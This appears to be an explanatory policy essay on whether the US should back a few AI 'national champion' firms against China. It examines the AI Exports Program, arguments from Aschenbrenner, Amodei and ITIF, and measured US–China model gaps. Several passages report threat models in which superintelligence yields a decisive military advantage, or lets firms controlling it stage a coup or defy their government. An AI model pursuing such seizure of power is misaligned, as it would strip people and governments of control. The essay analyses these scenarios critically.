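# Does winning the AI race for democracies require a few national champion firms?

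## The companies, the race and what makes a firm a national champion

United States policy on artificial intelligence (AI) now centers on competition with China. Some officials, companies and analysts argue that democracies can stay ahead only if they concentrate computing power, skilled people and state support in a few American companies, which the government should also protect. Writers on industrial policy call such firms national champions. Governments in Europe and Asia supported them in aircraft, cars, steel and computers for much of the twentieth century, and the term was long more common in France and South Korea than in the United States. In November 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that the Trump administration was about to name more than two dozen AI companies national champions.

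Judging the argument requires knowing who the companies are and what the race is supposed to be for. It also requires a definition of "national champion" that excludes firms that are merely large.

### Who builds the most capable AI

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training means running huge amounts of text, images and other data through a program and slightly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, at each step until its outputs become useful. In late 2026, the leading American frontier developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI also train large models.

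AI developers all need compute, the chips, data centres and electricity used to train and run models, and much of it comes from other companies. Nvidia designs the chips that most developers use. AMD is its nearest American competitor, and both rely on TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, to make their most advanced chips. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own very large data centres and rent out capacity as cloud services. Axios' *How Trump's planned AI exports program works* (2025) also lists lesser-known suppliers, including Dell for servers, IBM for data storage and Scale AI for data labelling. These roles overlap a good deal. Google designs its own chips, runs a cloud business and trains Gemini, while OpenAI and Anthropic rely heavily on capacity owned by larger companies.

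Among Chinese firms, DeepSeek and MiniMax specialise in models. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu are internet groups with models and cloud businesses, and Huawei makes chips and network equipment. Huawei is also the rival that American officials meet most often abroad. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration to name Nvidia, Microsoft among over two dozen AI* describes its expansion in Europe and Latin America. In October 2026 Chinese state media said that Beijing had cleared DeepSeek and MiniMax to take their models overseas, according to *Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to be AI ‘national champions’* (Stan, 2026). So the Chinese government also treats AI models as an export it should supervise.

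The US government has approved chip sales to Chinese companies that its policy aims to beat. A House of Representatives committee found that by May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 879,868 fairly powerful Nvidia and AMD chips to companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of what the two firms had asked to sell. These included 150,000 for Tencent and its subsidiaries, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu, according to WFTV's *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*. Approval does not mean the chips were sold, and Nvidia said in November that it had stopped shipping the chip in question, the H200, to China.

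### What people mean by a race

Race framing describes AI development as a contest between states that one side will win and the other lose. People who use it often disagree about what counts as winning. Some focus on the frontier and argue that the country whose developers first train a sufficiently capable model gains a lead that others cannot close. Others focus on diffusion, the spread of the technology through a country's firms, public services and armed forces. A third group focuses on whose chips and models the rest of the world will buy.

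The America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group close to the Trump administration, takes this last view. Its paper *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that the country with the largest ecosystem of developers and compatible software around its technology will win. The paper's example is Nvidia, which sells its chips together with proprietary software, CUDA, that researchers have come to prefer. A laboratory with years of code written for CUDA would find it hard to switch, even to a chip that is just as fast.

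This account convincingly explains one company's hold on its customers, but it applies less well to countries. A ministry in a third country can buy American chips and use them to run a Chinese open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. It is then unclear which ecosystem has won the sale.

How many companies a government should care about also depends on what the race is for. If the aim is to build the most capable model, only the few firms able to do so matter. If the aim is to win foreign customers, a country wants as many good sellers as it can find, including firms that will never train a frontier model.

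### Four tests for a national champion

A national champion is a company that passes four tests:

1. The state selects it. Officials choose the firm, by name or through conditions that only it can meet.
2. The state gives it advantages that its rivals cannot get, such as cheap credit, reserved contracts or exemption from a rule.
3. The state shields it from competition or from failure. It may keep entrants out, wave a merger through, or rescue the company when it runs out of money.
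4. The state expects it to serve national aims, including when another course would pay better.

Firms can pass these tests by degrees, and a company can gradually become a national champion without any official announcing it. Protection probably affects a firm's behavior the most. A company that receives a subsidy but can still lose its customers has to keep them happy. Once it knows that the government will not let it fail, that pressure weakens, and its managers have reason to spend more time dealing with officials.

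The definition leaves out several kinds of company that people often call champions, including those that are only dominant in their market. Google handles the great majority of the world's web searches, but it became dominant because customers chose it, and no official had selected it for that role. The US Justice Department responded to its dominance in 2020 by suing it under antitrust law rather than protecting it.

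Defence contractors come closer to being national champions, since they depend on the state for money and serve its purposes. They usually don't qualify, however, because they can lose contracts to rivals. Lockheed Martin beat Boeing to the contract for the F-35 fighter in 2001, and in 2025 the US Air Force gave the contract for its next fighter, the F-47, to Boeing. A contractor becomes a champion when the government decides it cannot do without that supplier and starts awarding it contracts to keep it in business.

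National champions also differ from state-owned companies in who owns them. The government appoints a state-owned company's managers and can tell them what to do. A champion usually has private shareholders who keep the profits, so the state has to bargain for what it wants, although Washington's recent purchases of shares in private companies make this distinction less clear. A single government project gives the state more control than either arrangement. In the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the US government directed the work, paid for it and owned the result. Companies such as DuPont were hired to build and operate plants, and there was no market in which a favoured firm could have had rivals.

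### The American AI Exports Program

These distinctions are easy enough to draw for fighter aircraft and atomic bombs, but harder for the programme the press applied the phrase to in November 2026.

The American AI Exports Program began with Executive Order 14320, which President Trump signed on 23 July 2025. Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), a law firm's summary, quotes the order's aim to "decrease international dependence on AI technologies developed by our adversaries". The plan was to export the "full stack", a single American package of everything a foreign customer needs to use AI, from chips to finished applications. The South China Morning Post quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promising a future in which the United States leads AI.

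In March 2026 the Department of Commerce (2026) announced a call for proposals. The full text, in the Federal Register (2026), invites companies to form "pre-set" consortia, standing teams that offer a complete package without a particular buyer in mind. Each package must cover five layers: hardware, data, models, security and applications. An American company must act as each consortium's anchor member, submitting the proposal and answering for the group. The department presumes that hardware meets its test of American content if at least 51 per cent of the value originates in the United States. Americans must normally own and control at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model, but an open-weight model from a friendly country can also qualify if an American-controlled company deploys and supports it. Chinese companies cannot take part as members, subcontractors or local partners.

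Applications closed on 30 June, and the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026) reports that there were 78. By early October the department had replaced "AI" with "SI", for "Super Intelligence", and renamed the programme the American SI Exports Program (International Trade Administration, *National SI Center*, 2026).

The Wall Street Journal's report appeared on Sunday 15 November. As Stan summarises it, people familiar with the plans expected Lutnick to present a list of at least 25 "national champions" in AI, perhaps within the week. The list would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon, and was meant to help such companies win foreign business from Chinese competitors. The day after the report, the Commerce Department designated 33 consortia. Several companies lead more than one, so the list has only 19 distinct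 anchor companies, according to The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected*. They include Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake and the security company Palo Alto Networks.

These are very probably the champions that the Journal had in mind. Hindustan Times took the benefits of champion status from the Commerce Department's page on the export programme, and the official and the timing also match. But *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) still described the champions on 19 November as companies that the administration had yet to name, and *美国推动全栈 AI / SI 技术出海*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, also treated the champions list as a separate plan. "More than two dozen" companies does not match the 19 anchors either, but the consortia's other members could make up the difference.

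The department's rules already use the phrase "national champion", but with nearly the reverse meaning. In the Federal Register notice, a "National Champion Enterprise" is a foreign company. In exceptional cases, the department may let one be the main hardware supplier or the model provider in an American package. The package must be for that company's home country. Under this provision, a French developer could in principle supply the models in a package for France, but not in one for Brazil. Washington would rather have such companies as partners than as competitors.

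### What designation gives

American officials will offer each designated package to foreign buyers as part of what the Department of Commerce's *AI Consortia* calls a "menu". The consortium gets three main forms of support: officials introduce it to foreign governments and advocate for it, its export licence applications get priority review, and the department gives it priority referrals to the federal agencies that finance exports.

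Each of these has limits. The Federal Register notice offers "one or more" of the benefits, when officials judge them to be in the national interest. It does not guarantee a licence, a loan or advocacy in any specific deal, and the financing agencies still apply their own lending standards. Designation also does not guarantee a customer, because the foreign buyer still chooses.

Priority review may be the most valuable item. The law firm's summary on Mondaq mentions reports of large licensing backlogs and staff departures at the Commerce Department. In the same week as the designations, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which extends the licence requirement for advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule exempts chips bound for companies headquartered in the United States,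 if those companies meet reporting conditions. A local buyer in Jakarta has no such exemption, so a seller who can get that buyer's licence approved quickly has an advantage.

### The programme against the four tests

The Commerce Secretary decides on each designation after consulting the Departments of State, War and Energy and the White House science office, but the process is more like granting a permit than picking a winner. The call sets no cap or ranking and commits the department to designate every proposal it finds to be in the national interest. Unsuccessful applicants can revise their proposals and try again. By 16 November, 33 of the 78 applications (about 42 per cent) had succeeded, and the department presented these as a first group.

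Chinese companies cannot get these advantages at all. American companies without a designation are at a disadvantage, because giving others priority for licences delays theirs, but they are not excluded. From 30 November a second route opens for "on-demand" consortia, which form around a single foreign deal and need to supply only the layers that deal requires. The department still offers its ordinary export services to everyone, and under the Federal Register notice it remains free to support companies outside the programme.

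The programme offers far less protection than a national champion would enjoy. The notice states that designation confers no antitrust immunity. It also allows the department to help one designated consortium against another, and several of the 33 packages on the menu will presumably compete for the same buyers. It does not commit the government to rescuing a member that gets into trouble. The one opening for stronger protection is that applicants may say which kinds of federal support they would find most useful. The examples include loan guarantees, equity investments and political risk insurance, all of which shift some of the possible losses from the company to the taxpayer. The call promises none of these, but a consortium that obtained enough of them would look much more like a champion than one that merely appears on the menu.

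Every proposal has to explain how it advances the order's national objectives. The other requirements are light, with no sales targets and no obligation for companies to give up profitable markets. Companies also do not seem to need good relations with the government to be listed, if the Journal was right to expect Anthropic on the list. Anthropic had fallen out with the Pentagon earlier in the year over military uses of its models.

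"Favoured exporters" describes these companies better than "national champions" does. The argument for champions in AI is mainly about what the government does at home, where Microsoft's consortia have no protection from IBM's. The "national champions" label fits better abroad. A ministry in Nairobi, for example, sees the United States government presenting American suppliers, helping to finance them and keeping Chinese companies out of the package, much as governments have long done for their champions in foreign markets.

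### Would the deals have happened anyway?

Critics of the programme have mostly asked whether it changes anything. In *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) urge the administration to use it for economic statecraft, and warn against merely giving official approval to deals that industry would pursue anyway. The worry seems plausible, since Microsoft and IBM had large foreign businesses long before they were designated, and Stan reports that Salesforce says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries. The next foreign contract such a company signs could be counted as a success for the programme even if the programme did nothing to bring it about.

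A fair test would compare the outcomes of designated packages with those of similar packages that were not selected. The 78 applications allow only a rough comparison, because the department presumably chose the stronger proposals. The first designations were made only days ago, so no such evidence can exist yet.

Government backing could also produce projects that no customer really wants. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that officials check proposals for lasting demand at the planned scale and not let diplomatic symbolism override commercial sense. It cites a one-gigawatt data centre in Kenya, a venture of Microsoft and the Emirati company G42, which has reportedly stalled. The two criticisms conflict to some extent, because a programme that backs only deals with proven demand will tend to back deals that would have gone ahead anyway. Backing is useful when a buyer wants the American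 package but a slow licence or missing finance would otherwise prevent the sale.

### Many exporters and few developers

The export programme helps companies sell what they already make. Even if it were very effective, it would differ from the policy that advocates of consolidation want. Consolidation means gathering compute, talent or state support in fewer organisations, by policy or by market forces. The programme does not give any developer extra compute for training, merge laboratories or prevent newcomers from reaching the frontier. Salesforce, one of the first companies to confirm its place, is not a frontier developer. Stan describes Salesforce's package as a cloud service with data tools and AI agents that run partly on Salesforce's own models and partly on those of other companies.

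Every package needs chips and at least one model, and the Federal Register notice lets a company join as many consortia as it likes. A few suppliers could therefore be part of most of the 33 packages, with Nvidia the obvious candidate for the hardware. This makes the number of consortia a poor guide to how many companies supply the compute and frontier models. If the same two or three developers supply the models for most packages, foreign sales will add to their revenue and perhaps to their lead over other American developers. The market would then consolidate with the government's help, even though the government had not chosen those developers over their American rivals.

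## The argument for backing a few firms, set out in premises

The export programme leaves American AI companies to compete with one another at home. People who want national champions in the full sense need a reason for the government to go further, by favouring a few companies or by shielding the largest from competitors and regulators. Hardly anyone sets out the whole case in one place. Pieced together from testimony, essays and company submissions since 2018, it has five premises:

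1. It matters greatly that democracies lead in AI.
2. Leading at the frontier decides the contest.
3. Only a few firms can reach the frontier.
4. The state must therefore back and protect those firms.
5. The power this gives the firms at home is a lesser danger than losing.

The argument is strongest when its premises are taken together. An authoritarian government far ahead in AI could coerce other countries and make itself impossible to remove. Whoever trains the most capable models first would gain such a lead, and training them costs so much that only a handful of companies can try. The Chinese state supports its companies, so American ones could lose without government support and with regulators trying to break them up. Backing them would make them very powerful at home, but American courts and voters could still curb them later, whereas nobody can vote out the Chinese Communist Party.

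### Why democracies should lead, and in what

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, stated premise 1 in a Washington Post op-ed in July 2024. He argued that either the United States and its allies would spread the benefits of AI, or authoritarian governments would use it to entrench their power, with "no third option" (quoted in Ma, *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, 2024). He warned that if they took the lead, these governments would build new cyberweapons and force companies to hand over user data.

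Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent restated the premise in a spring 2026 post, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. He wrote that the real threat to AI safety was letting "any nation other than the United States" set the global standard. Taken literally, that rules out Britain and France as well as China, so Bessent was defending American leadership more than democratic leadership.

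Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the fullest argument for the first two premises in *Situational Awareness*, a June 2024 series of essays about superintelligence, meaning AI systems much smarter than humans. One of the essays, *The Free World Must Prevail*, points out that dictators have always faced the risk of a coup or a popular revolt. A ruler with superintelligence could remove that risk by staffing the army and police with machines programmed to obey. Aschenbrenner puts his trust in experiment, competition and the correction of errors, and does not claim to know that Western values are the right ones. That is a good reason to deny anyone such power, and it applies to an American company or president as much as to the Chinese government.

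His argument for premise 2 is that AI could speed up military research. Once AI can do the work of scientists and engineers, a country could run billions of copies and complete decades of weapons development in a few years. He compares the likely result to the 1991 Gulf War, in which a coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could matter as much, and might be enough to disable an enemy's nuclear forces. If AI also speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could be enough.

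Other writers call this a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. The step from research to weapons seems the easiest to doubt, since someone still has to test and build what the machines design. Aschenbrenner grants that such frictions exist but doesn't think they would protect the side that is behind.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a related strategy in his essay "Machines of Loving Grace" (2024). According to Transformer, he called it an "entente" and credited the idea to a draft from RAND, a research institute. Allied countries would scale up AI quickly while keeping advanced chips from their rivals. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of the economic benefits in exchange for becoming liberal democracies, and those that refused would face a superior military equipped with AI. The allies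 could carry out this strategy without favouring any particular company. By January 2026 Amodei also doubted that political systems were mature enough for the power AI would bring, in an essay covered in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

The Trump administration relies much less on premise 2. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring a race for "global dominance", but the reason it gives is about diffusion: "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" (quoted in *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China*, a paper from the advisory firm American Global Strategies). David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, likewise defined winning as a world that runs on American technology. His colleague Sriram Krishnan dismissed the idea that artificial general intelligence, AI that matches people at most intellectual work, was imminent.

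The plan's main measures fit this view. According to Transformer's summary, they include removing regulatory barriers, speeding up construction of AI infrastructure, discouraging state AI laws and buying more AI for the government, especially the armed forces. A company far from the frontier could benefit from all of them.

### Why only a few firms can do it

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, defended his company's size in a CNN interview by saying that big companies were investing the most in AI and could afford to wait five or ten years for a return, as Gizmodo reported. A week after the Action Plan appeared, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, likewise argued that developing advanced AI takes enormous amounts of data, compute and energy, so the companies with the most capital are best placed to do it. The largest technology firms had committed $320 billion to AI for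 2025.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank, argues that dominant companies are normal in the tech industry. One reason is that products are expensive to develop but cheap to supply to each extra customer, so the biggest seller has the lowest average cost. ITIF's *Dominant Companies Are Part of the Tech Industry’s DNA* (2025) gives ten such reasons. ITIF took the first seven word for word from ChatGPT, saying they represent prevailing thinking.

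This evidence shows that large companies have an advantage, but it doesn't establish premise 3, which requires that nobody else can reach the frontier. R Street itself expects big companies' investments in start-ups to help create the products that displace them. Microsoft's $13 billion investment in OpenAI shows how a newcomer can pay for frontier models with an incumbent's money.

ITIF also predicts that many of the dominant firms of coming decades will be companies that don't exist today. If so, a government that wants to back the winners can't yet identify them, and protecting today's leaders could keep their successors out.

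### What the companies and their defenders ask for

The first well-known version of premise 4 was about social media. In April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to Congress after a data leak, and a photographer captured his notes. His prepared answer to questions about breaking up Facebook was that American technology companies were a "key asset for America" and that a "break up strengthens Chinese companies", according to Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018). He also said aloud that Chinese internet companies were a real strategic and competitive threat, as Quartz's *Zuckerberg’s talking points* reports. The notes include no explanation of how a breakup would help Chinese companies, and an independent Instagram might have competed with them just as hard.

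Eric Schmidt, who ran Google and later chaired a national commission on AI, made the case more often and with more reasoning. In 2019 he said that Western "regulatory bias" against American firms gave China an advantage, according to Boing Boing's *Big Tech* (2019). A year later he agreed with Congressman Will Hurd that breaking up great American companies was not the way to out-compete China, according to Fortune (2020). In Axios' *Eric Schmidt's China alarm* (2022) he calls antitrust "a domestic issue" and says the real issue is competing with China and winning.

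In *Eric Schmidt on Confronting China*, an interview with the Washington think tank CEPA, Schmidt predicts that European technology companies will become "regulated regional champions" with no global platforms, and says that global platforms are "where the game is won". He accepts that the industry has excesses and wants laws against specific harms. He treats domestic and foreign issues separately, which works only if competition at home doesn't affect how well companies do abroad. His opponents think it has a large effect.

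ITIF's *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* adds an argument about public money. It argues that the national debt will force years of austerity, so the CHIPS and Science Act's subsidies for chip factories were a one-off and Washington cannot match Beijing's spending. It concludes that companies must fund the research from their own revenue. In 2021, five American technology companies spent more on research and development than the top 81 Chinese-owned firms combined, and ITIF argues that antitrust action would weaken those five. It cites the electronics firm RCA, which the Justice Department forced to give away its patents, with Japanese manufacturers gaining the most.

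This argument gives a government reason to leave rich companies alone, but gives one that is short of money very little reason to subsidise them. If high profits pay for the research, customers are funding it instead of taxpayers.

ITIF's account of China is less certain. Its *Tip of the Iceberg* (2025) counts antitrust rules that encourage large firms as one of China's advantages, but in the CEPA interview Schmidt mentions Beijing's crackdown on its own large technology companies.

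In its proposals for the Action Plan, OpenAI (2025) sought government support as well as lighter regulation. It warned the White House that America's lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It supported government purchase guarantees, tax credits and loans for AI infrastructure, and asked for faster permits. It also wanted the right to train on copyrighted material, and relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with federal officials.

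Most of this help would be open to any American AI company. OpenAI lists "free and fair competition" among its democratic principles, and notes that newcomers find it especially hard to compete for capital with hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies. A few items would favour firms near the frontier, including faster security clearance for frontier laboratories and a quicker route to government sales. One suggested criterion for the quicker route is having a model that ranks in the top 20 on a recognised test.

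Premise 5 gets much less attention. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen comes closest to stating it. In an essay against AI safety regulation, which Transformer quotes, he wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". This implies that any danger from companies at home is smaller, but he would need to prove that ranking.

ITIF does consider the other side, listing seven possible harms from dominant firms, including dependence on a few suppliers and capture, in which a public body comes to serve the interests of the companies it oversees. It concludes that about 75 years of American leadership in the industry, along with the challenge from China, decisively favor dominant firms. The record shows that the United States led while it had dominant firms, but not that it led because of them. The listed harms are also those of ordinary large companies, and a company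 holding the kind of weapon Aschenbrenner describes would be much more dangerous.

Many of those making this argument stand to profit if people believe it. Facebook, Google and OpenAI obviously do, and Transformer reports that soon after publishing his essays, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres and is now said to manage over $1.5 billion. These interests are a good reason to check their factual claims against evidence from other sources, especially claims about what China is doing, but they cannot show that a premise is false or that the conclusion does not follow.

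### Three policies that need different premises

Proponents of backing a few firms recommend three different policies, which people often treat as one. The government could refrain from breaking up the large firms, actively support them, or, most drastically, merge their efforts. Justifying each policy by competition with China requires a different set of premises.

| Premise | Do not break the firms up | Actively support them | Merge their efforts |
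|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Democracies must lead | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2. The frontier decides | No | Only if the help is for frontier models | Yes, and a lead of months must matter |
| 3. Few firms can reach it | No, it is enough that size helps | Only if the help goes to a few firms | Yes, and pooling must work better than rivalry |
| 4. The state must back and protect them | No | Yes | Yes, and it must direct the work |
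| 5. Power at home is the lesser danger | Mildly: ordinary law must be able to handle the harm | Yes, if the help strengthens a few firms | Yes, for the state's power as well |

Zuckerberg, Schmidt, ITIF and the R Street Institute all defend the mildest policy, which is compatible with much antitrust enforcement. R Street says that leading firms should not be immune and that enforcers should pursue particular violations. American Global Strategies wants regulators to keep acting against exclusionary conduct and anticompetitive mergers without punishing firms for their size.

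A company starts to become a national champion when officials drop a sound antitrust case because of who the defendant is, not when they think breakups are a poor remedy in general. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) noted that technology companies' sheer scale can help American military and intelligence work, but that keeping them intact also carries risks.

Some active support, such as a new power line or a general tax credit, is open to any developer, so a government can offer it without deciding how many firms can reach the frontier. If the government reserves support for a few companies, it needs premise 3 to be true and has to pick the right companies.

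In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the leading laboratories will "voluntarily" merge into a national effort by 2027 or 2028, perhaps as a joint venture with the government and the cloud companies. Congress would spend trillions on chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

He argues that private companies cannot protect their models from Chinese spies and that competition pushes them to neglect safety. He says a single project could pool scientists and chips, and could use part of its lead to slow down when a system looked dangerous. He presents his main claim as a prediction, though he also calls the project the only sane option.

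The dates he gave have not yet passed. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a blog post that checks his forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. Commercial deals and looser export controls differ from the security response he expected.

Aschenbrenner's project would put the companies under government command, which is nearly the opposite of making them champions. He thinks private chief executives with superintelligence could stage a coup against the US government, and he calls betting on their becoming "benevolent dictators" a radical proposal. He therefore rejects premise 5 as it applies to companies, but accepts concentrating power in the American state because courts, laws and the armed forces' own norms have restrained it before.

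### Why concentration does not require state backing

The earlier premises do not justify the "therefore" in premise 4. Suppose that democracies must lead, that the frontier decides the contest and that only three companies, all American, can reach it. Suppose also that these companies raise enough money privately, compete hard with each other and stay ahead of their Chinese rivals, while the government enforces the same laws against them as against everyone else. Premises 1 to 3 would all be true, but the state would not need to back any company. A government can even oppose a dominant firm, as the US government did when it sued Google over its search business.

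To reach premise 4, a defender has to show that the companies would fall behind without help, that the help would speed them up more than weaker competition would slow them down, and that no policy with fewer drawbacks is available. Tighter controls on chip exports or better protection against theft might widen the lead without favouring any company over its American rivals. Most of Altman's 2024 proposals were of this kind. Axios (2024) lists them as joint work on security, more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports and investment, and new international bodies.

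R Street reports that the largest technology firms committed $320 billion to AI in a year when the government was suing Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple and investigating Microsoft. This suggests that large companies can spend heavily on AI without a promise of state protection, which weakens the argument that they need it. The figure does not settle whether breakups are wise, because the firms might have invested even more without the lawsuits, and an actual breakup could do harm that the threat of one did not.

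Premises 2 and 5 also conflict. If a few months' lead would let a country overpower its rivals, the company that controls the model might be able to defy its own government too, which makes it much less plausible that courts and voters could curb the company later. If AI is less decisive than that, the company is less dangerous at home, but coming second is also less dangerous, which weakens the case for giving up normal competition.

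A defender could reply that an AI advantage may be decisive between countries only after a government has built it into weapons, and that a democratic government may be able to keep control of those weapons. This is a reasonable reply, but it depends on the state keeping control of companies that it has just made harder to replace by backing them.

### Who accepts the whole argument

Few of these authors accept all five premises. Aschenbrenner won't trust companies with the power. Amodei's 2024 strategy is about countries, and OpenAI supports newcomers in its submission. ITIF comes closest to defending dominant firms in general, but its argument covers the whole technology industry and does not depend on who leads at the frontier.

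ITIF uses the phrase "national champions" for Bull, Nixdorf, Olivetti and Siemens. Europe once had high hopes for these companies in computing, but they fell far behind the Americans. ITIF thinks China's and India's large firms will be much harder to beat.

The Trump administration, which published the Action Plan, did not accept the whole argument either. When the plan came out, the Justice Department was trying to break up Google. The R Street Institute complained that Mark Meador, whom Trump had recently appointed to the Federal Trade Commission, had written that "big is bad". The argument combines several people's views, so refuting one part of it may leave some of those views untouched. For example, evidence that superintelligence is far off would badly weaken Aschenbrenner's case but barely affect ITIF's.

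Others oppose consolidation because they want democracies to lead. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said in 2021 that American technology leadership had to be built "on competition, not on concentration" (quoted in Laskai and Foster, 2024). Brookings' *Digital Competition with China Starts with Competition at Home* (2020) assumes that China threatens the existing world order, but it accuses large American companies of using the race as a "smokescreen" for practices that harm consumers. It proposes giving more firms access to the digital assets they need to compete.

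An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute also accepts that great powers are competing and that innovation is essential, but it argues that relying on a few large technology companies reduces competition and therefore innovation. It adds that these companies' business ties with China give Beijing leverage over the United States. A large company can therefore be a weakness in the contest if it earns much of its money from China.

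Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on the risks of AI, opposes the AI race itself. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, he argues that the strategy of Amodei and RAND goes against American security interests, whatever one thinks of China.

The sharpest dispute is between ITIF and Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission under Biden. Both want the United States to stay ahead, but they disagree about what past antitrust cases did. Khan credits action against dominant American technology firms with spurring innovation, and in a speech that ITIF quotes, she said that to stay ahead "we need to protect innovation from our monopolies". ITIF blames the cases against RCA and AT&T for letting foreign companies take over consumer electronics and telecoms equipment.

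## What it would mean for democracies to win

Staying ahead of China could mean at least four things. A country could reach a decisive strategic advantage first, keep a lasting lead in the capability of its models, spread AI through its economy and armed forces faster than its rivals, or have companies that hold the larger share of the world market. China could lose on one of these measures and win on another. How many companies a government needs to care about also varies a good deal with which of them it is pursuing.

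### Reaching a decisive advantage first

A country would win in this sense once it could impose its will on every rival, including those with nuclear weapons. Having the best model would not be enough, because engineers and soldiers would still have to turn it into something that disables an enemy's forces before the enemy can respond.

In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin, who spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, doubts that such a lead could last. He argues that AI development has no finish line and that software and know-how are much harder to lock up than fissile material, and America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. He thinks the advantage could vanish within weeks or months unless Washington were willing to use an untested superintelligent system immediately in a pre-emptive attack on China, which would invite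 devastating retaliation.

The nuclear comparison supports him only in part. The first atomic bomb did little to help design the next one, whereas a superintelligent system might help a great deal with its own successor. But the comparison does show that a democracy may hold an overwhelming weapon and decline to use it against a rival, since the United States did not force the Soviet Union to abandon its bomb programme between 1945 and 1949. A win of this kind would last only while rivals could not catch up, or while the winner was willing to stop them by force. Amodei proposes offering benefits to countries that liberalise, in order to turn a temporary lead into a settlement before the lead runs out.

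One company would be enough to win, since only the first to finish matters. But a government would not know in advance which company that would be, and several serious attempts are more likely to succeed than one, unless splitting the chips between them slows them all down.

### Keeping a lead in capability

A country wins in this sense if its best model stays ahead of its rivals' best for years. The United States has managed that so far. Epoch AI, a research institute, combines results from many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model to hold the top score since 2023 has been American.

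Individual companies have been much less able to keep the lead. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for roughly a year after its release in March 2023, but the next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. In December 2025 Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152, a difference well within the margin of error. A few developers that keep overtaking one another can therefore maintain a national lead that none of them could maintain alone. Winning in this sense requires a small number of capable companies, but it is not a reason to protect them from competing with each other.

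It also has no obvious end. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would have to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She quotes Amodei as saying the lead should be "as large as possible". A government with that goal could never decide that a company had received enough help.

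### How far behind Chinese models are

The most detailed public measurement comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks covering cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. To combine the results it borrowed a method from school testing, with models as the students and tasks as the exam questions. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the probability that the model solves the task is

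p = σ(θ − δ),

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance. CAISI looked for the abilities and difficulties that best fitted all the results, then compared the trend of the best American models with that of the best Chinese ones.

DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, level with OpenAI's GPT-5. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. OpenAI's newer GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are more than 12 times as high.

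On the tests DeepSeek chose, its model had matched American models that were only about two months old. The difference comes mostly from tests that DeepSeek did not report. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, DeepSeek's model scored 90 per cent and the American model 96. On a private test of translating programs from one programming language to another, they scored 44 and 78 per cent. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private test is probably a better guide to how a model performs on unfamiliar work. Graylin, without giving a method, puts the gap at two to three months, close to DeepSeek's own result.

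Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Tom's Hardware, late November 2026) reports that Epoch's more recent comparison of Zhipu's GLM 5.3 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 found a gap of six to seven months, and suggests that the gap may be growing to nine. American officials have made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips elsewhere in Asia, and American developers have strengthened their defences against distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of another company's model.

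The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used a narrower measure, 70 tests of specific cyber skills, to compare open-weight models with closed ones, whose developers don't release the parameters. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

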